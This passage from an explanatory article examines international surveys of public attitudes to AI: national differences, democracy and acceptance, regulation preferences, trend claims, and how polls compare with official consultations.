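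The evidence on the other side concerns which polls are available. Dreksler and colleagues wrote an article for policymakers on the website of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They had built a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies around the world, but nearly all the figures in the article come from the United States or the United Kingdom. The main exception is an October 2022 survey in which 71% of people worldwide disagreed that AI needs no regulation. The article acknowledges its focus on the two countries and calls for governments to fund regular surveys that allow comparison between countries.

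Dependence on American data is probably greatest for detailed policy questions. The public opinion chapter of the 2026 Stanford AI Index covers worldwide attitudes to AI and its effect on jobs, as well as worldwide trust in institutions, but its section on attitudes to AI regulation covers only the United States.

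## Why countries differ and what policymakers can infer

People in some countries think much better of AI than people in others, and several researchers have searched survey data for the reason. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025), a working paper from the Hungarian research institute KRTK, compares average attitudes in the 47-country online survey by Gillespie and colleagues with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. The index scores countries from 0 to 10 on matters such as elections and civil liberties. People in more democratic countries accepted AI less, trusted it less and expected less of its accuracy and safety.

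The researchers fitted a straight line to the 47 countries:

average acceptance = constant + *b* × democracy score + effects of control variables

Without controls, each extra point on the democracy index went with a 0.133-point drop in acceptance (*b* = −0.133), so a country five points higher on the index was predicted to score 0.67 lower on acceptance. With controls for age, sex, education, national income and AI literacy, *b* shrank to −0.046 and the predicted difference to 0.23. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 0.05 to 0.4, so the true difference could be close to zero. The result for trust also shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

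Kiss and Rosa-García still found the link between democracy and acceptance of AI when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they added a measure of how individualistic each country is. They also found it when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, so it is unlikely that the link arose because AI weakened democracy in the countries that now welcome it.

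The researchers suggest that people who live with opaque government decisions get used to them, and so mind less when a machine's decisions are opaque. But their data don't measure whether this happens, and other explanations fit as well. Democracies tend to be richer and have older populations, and their newspapers are freer to report AI's failures. The full model has 11 explanatory variables and only about four countries per variable, too few to separate influences that usually occur together.

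The control for AI literacy is also doubtful, because it relies on respondents' own reports of their knowledge, skill and training. People who like AI may learn more about it, which would make literacy partly a result of the attitude it is supposed to explain. Coverage bias could also contribute, since the survey was online and many of the less democratic countries are poorer. Kiss and Rosa-García acknowledge this problem and describe their results as correlations, not causal effects.

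### Differences within countries

The results of one telephone survey are hard to reconcile with the idea that democracy by itself makes people wary of AI. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) analyses Pew Research Center's interviews with 32,330 adults in 20 economies between December 2019 and March 2020. Pew asked whether AI was mostly a good or a bad thing for society, and 65% of those who chose one of those answers said good. Taiwan (80%), South Korea (78%) and Japan (78%) are democracies, yet their publics were far more positive than Americans (56%) or Russians (63%). Opinion may have changed since ChatGPT was released.

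Rice and Wu found that the economy a person lived in explained only 5–7% of the variation in answers. Such a small share is compatible with large national differences. Suppose that 40% of people in one country and 60% in another of equal size call AI a good thing. Half of the combined population does so, which gives the answers a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each country is 0.1 away from the average, so the variance between countries is 0.1² = 0.01. The 20-point gap therefore explains only 4% of the variation. In Rice and Wu's data, the gap between the extremes, France and India, was 41 points.

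A person's view of science predicted their opinion of AI better than any other individual trait. Respondents rated science's effects on society as mostly negative, evenly mixed or mostly positive, and each step up multiplied the odds of a favourable opinion of AI by 1.72, which would raise a 50% chance to 63%. This pattern was statistically significant in 19 of the 20 economies, and a similar one for trust in institutions was significant in 17. Even so, all the traits and the economies together explained less than a fifth of the variation in opinions of AI.

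In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) found the same pattern in provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 country samples. Optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of believing that AI is good for humanity, and among the leading predictors in every country. But the group of countries with the most favourable average view of AI was religious and traditional, and not especially optimistic about science. A trait that explains why some Indians like AI more than other Indians do may therefore not explain why Indians like it more than Americans do.

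Loewen, who led GPO-AI, also co-wrote a study that attributed little of the variation in people's views to their country. Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues (2024), in *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?*, surveyed 16,911 people in 2019 and 2020 in 16 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The survey listed eight reasons why a government might let algorithms or AI make decisions, such as reducing fraud or avoiding officials' biases. Overall, 55.6% of respondents accepted at least five reasons, with national figures ranging from 44.3% in France to 67.2% in Italy. The researchers attributed only about 2% of the variance to differences between countries, and concluded that age, education, gender and income explained most of the variation between countries.

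The reported effects look too small to support that conclusion. Other things being equal, the oldest respondent accepted about 1.2 more reasons than the youngest, and highly educated people accepted about 0.6 more than the least educated. The average Italian and the average French person differ far less in age and schooling than these extremes, so these traits can account for only a small part of the 23-point gap. The sample also covered only Canada and 15 European countries, so it does little to explain why Kenya or India differs from the United States.

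Researchers cannot randomly assign countries a political system or a view of science. Surveys that followed the same countries as their institutions changed would be better evidence of why countries differ than these one-time surveys, although other things would change too.

### Candour in authoritarian states

The link between democracy and acceptance could also arise if people in authoritarian states hide their doubts about AI. Where a government promotes AI as a national project, respondents may suspect that criticizing AI will look like criticizing the government, especially if the operator of an online panel knows who they are. In GPO-AI, only 3% of Chinese respondents reported a negative opinion of AI.

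Some evidence suggests that respondents in repressive countries do not withhold all criticism. Chinese respondents in GPO-AI named almost as many worries about AI as Americans did. The link with democracy also holds when China and the three Arab states are excluded, which suggests that fear in the most repressive countries does not fully explain it. Questions about the government are riskier to answer than questions about technology, so Chinese figures on trust in regulation are more suspect than those on job losses.

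Researchers could measure the problem with a list experiment. They would show half the respondents three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half would see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "the government is too enthusiastic about AI". If the first group agreed with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 1.8, about 30% of people would hold the sensitive view, though no individual would have revealed it. If far fewer people expressed that view when asked directly, it would show that people were holding back. GPO-AI's public summaries do not mention such a test.

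### Trade-offs and rivalries

GPO-AI asked people what worried them, but not what they would accept in return for a benefit. A conjoint experiment can measure such trade-offs. Each respondent judges packages whose features vary at random, for example one in which AI lowers prices and eliminates factory jobs, and another in which prices stay the same and jobs increase. Because the features vary independently, the difference in average support between packages with and without lower prices shows how much lowering prices affects support, averaged across the job outcomes.

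*Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Globalization* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2025), which Loewen again co-authored, reports such an experiment with 6,000 Americans and Canadians. The scenarios attributed changes in jobs and prices to generative AI or to offshoring (moving work abroad). Respondents were at least as sensitive to prices as to employment in every scenario. They also preferred AI to offshoring, and this preference was strongest among Democrats.

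Jobs tied for first place among the 11 worries on GPO-AI's list, but the list did not include the cost of living, and respondents did not have to make trade-offs. A politician who read only the list could underestimate how many voters would tolerate some job losses in exchange for cheaper goods. The experiment does not show how much job loss voters would generally accept for a given drop in prices, because the answer depends on how large the changes in the scenarios were. Voters may also react differently when the lost job is their own.

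Respondents' preferred remedy was retraining for workers, followed by regulation and then a stronger safety net, according to Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*. Those who thought AI would replace workers were more likely to favour immigration restrictions and taxes on companies that use robots, while those who thought it would make workers more productive leaned towards education and social insurance. People who agree that AI will affect jobs can therefore want quite different laws.

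The United States and Canada are too similar to show whether these preferences hold elsewhere. *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) reports a 2019 conjoint experiment in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China, where participants chose which of two algorithms to prohibit. Unemployment and ethical faults such as discrimination both influenced the choice, and their relative importance varied considerably by country. But the experiment had only 932 participants, and those in India were mostly urban, educated men, so its national comparisons are weak evidence.

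Publics can also disagree about which government to trust because each favours its own. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, asked parallel questions in the United States and China about whom people trusted to govern AI. Americans and Chinese each trusted their own government most and the rival's least, with the European Union, technology companies and research institutes in between. Chinese respondents may have exaggerated their trust in Beijing, but Americans showed the same pattern, so a lack of candour is unlikely to have created it.

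An institution can come first in such a ranking without being trusted much. In Pew's 2025 survey, for example, more Americans distrusted than trusted their own country to regulate AI. But the rivalry still matters for any agreement between the two governments, because if each public distrusts the other side's regulator, both may accept checks by a third party more readily than each other's assurances. Li also found that people who thought AI was good for society and supported international cooperation trusted a wider range of institutions, including the rival country's.

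### Which rules people want

A public that is enthusiastic about AI may still want it regulated, so general sentiment can be a poor guide to the demand for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested preferences about rules directly with a conjoint experiment in December 2025. They recruited 14,239 people in seven countries through an online survey company, with quotas for age, gender and education. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, although opinion of AI in GPO-AI was very positive in China and comparatively negative in the other two.

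Respondents then chose between pairs of proposals. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to government or technology companies, and worked nationally or internationally.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or companies | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
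| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

Safety was the strongest preference overall. Proposals that put it first won about 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those that put innovation first. The gaps on the other two questions were about a quarter as large. Preferences also depended on what AI was used for. People had no clear preference between government and companies for rules on AI at work, but they preferred government for policing and warfare.

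Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which emphasises innovation and leaves much to the market, does not match what Americans want. Their results support this as a statement about broad priorities. But respondents chose between short descriptions of hypothetical rules, and even the less popular options scored above the midpoint when rated separately. A preference for "safety" in the abstract does not show how much longer people would wait for a new medical tool, or whether they would support licences for AI developers.

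Separate questions about each option are even less informative. Dreksler and colleagues cite a worldwide survey from October 2022 in which 67% thought governments and existing regulators should regulate AI, 67% wanted an independent AI regulator, 64% wanted industry to do it and 70% favoured a combination. Advocates of any of these arrangements could therefore cite majority support. Dreksler and colleagues also cite a July 2023 poll in which American voters preferred international to national regulation by 41% to 24% after reading arguments for both, whereas Americans in the 2025 conjoint had no clear preference. Opinion may have changed between the two surveys, or the arguments may have influenced the 2023 responses.

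### Claims about trends

Don Lenihan, a Canadian writer on public engagement, has read GPO-AI as evidence of growing polarisation over AI in the G7. The survey covered all seven G7 countries but had only one wave, so it cannot show change over time. Disagreement between countries or a negative average is also not enough to establish polarisation. A public that moved from 25% positive, 50% neutral and 25% negative to 40%, 20% and 40% would have polarised, even though its average opinion stayed the same. Detecting such a change requires asking comparable samples the same question at least twice.

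In GPO-AI's 2023 data, the public does not appear split into two camps, at least in Japan and Germany, where neutral answers were common. Later surveys are more useful for tracking trends, but most of the changes they record are towards pessimism, which is a different problem from polarisation. Dreksler and colleagues report that the share of British people who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits rose by five points between July 2022 and August 2023. In the United States, scepticism rose by eight points and excitement fell by five between December 2024 and March 2025.

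There is better evidence that AI could become a partisan issue in North America. A second paper by Borwein, Magistro, Loewen and their co-authors sorted about 6,000 American and Canadian respondents into four groups by their beliefs about AI's economic effects. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that the groups lined up with existing political preferences. These data were also collected at one point in time, so they show a division that politicians could exploit but can't show that it has widened.

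Dreksler and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that they knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of attitudes to AI in the United States. Repeating GPO-AI's questions would be a cheap way to start one for 21 countries, if the team published the original wording and kept the same recruitment method.

### Polls and official consultations

Governments can also learn what people think by inviting comments. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) cites GPO-AI as evidence that people have strong concerns about AI, and examines how three governments consulted the public about it. Australia received 510 submissions in 2023. In early 2024, the United States received 326 on whether developers should release the inner workings of powerful models for anyone to download, and Colombia received 73 on a national AI plan. The paper describes this as less than 1% of each population, but the share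 was far smaller, at about one submission for every 52,000 Australians, 700,000 Colombians or million Americans.

The respondents were also unusual. In Colombia, 58% came from universities, and only one submission was classed as an individual's. Individuals supplied about three-quarters of the American comments, but officials had posed 52 detailed sub-questions and done little to publicise the exercise beyond Washington. Anonymous commenters strongly favoured open AI systems, but it is impossible to tell from their comments how common that view was among Americans. GPO-AI had about twice as many Australian respondents as there were Australian submissions, and whatever the sample's flaws, the researchers had tried to match it to the population.

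The governments made limited use of the feedback they received. Colombia accepted comments for just over a week and published its final plan six days later, without identifying any changes that the comments had prompted. Australia did more, holding roundtables and an online town hall, publishing a response that matched concerns to planned measures, and setting up a temporary expert group. Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless judged that none of the three governments had been responsive. They cite an OECD finding that only 32% of people in its member countries think a government would be likely to adopt opinions from a public consultation.

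GPO-AI's respondents could only choose from the answers offered. In a consultation, a company or a civil rights group can explain why a draft rule would fail, propose different wording and raise a problem that no pollster thought to ask about. But a hundred submissions making the same point may come from a single campaign, so officials should judge submissions by their arguments rather than their number.

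Polls are most useful where organised interests would otherwise speak for everyone. Aaronson and Moreno point out that officials who struggle to understand AI tend to rely on experts, many of whom have ties to the companies that sell it. A good poll includes people who would never respond to an official request for comment. Dreksler and colleagues add that surveys can monitor AI's effects on people that are hard to measure in other ways. Rules that match public priorities may also be easier to enforce, and a government that knows Kenyans worry more about education than privacy can at least address that concern when it explains its policy.

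Policymakers have several reasons to be cautious about polls. Results easily change as people repeat them. GPO-AI found that 73% of respondents felt they understood what AI is, but Aaronson and Moreno report that 73% understood it. An official who relied on the second version might see little need for public education. Many people also have no settled view on technical questions, and a majority can favour a rule that is unworkable or that harms a minority too small to appear in the results. Polls are therefore more useful for learning which outcomes people care about than for choosing the legal means to achieve them.

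A government could combine the two methods by using a consultation to collect workable options and objections, then asking a probability sample to choose among the leading options, with the drawbacks of each stated. For example, respondents might choose between getting an AI medical tool sooner and having it independently tested for a year first. This question is closer to the decision the government has to make than asking whether people support AI.
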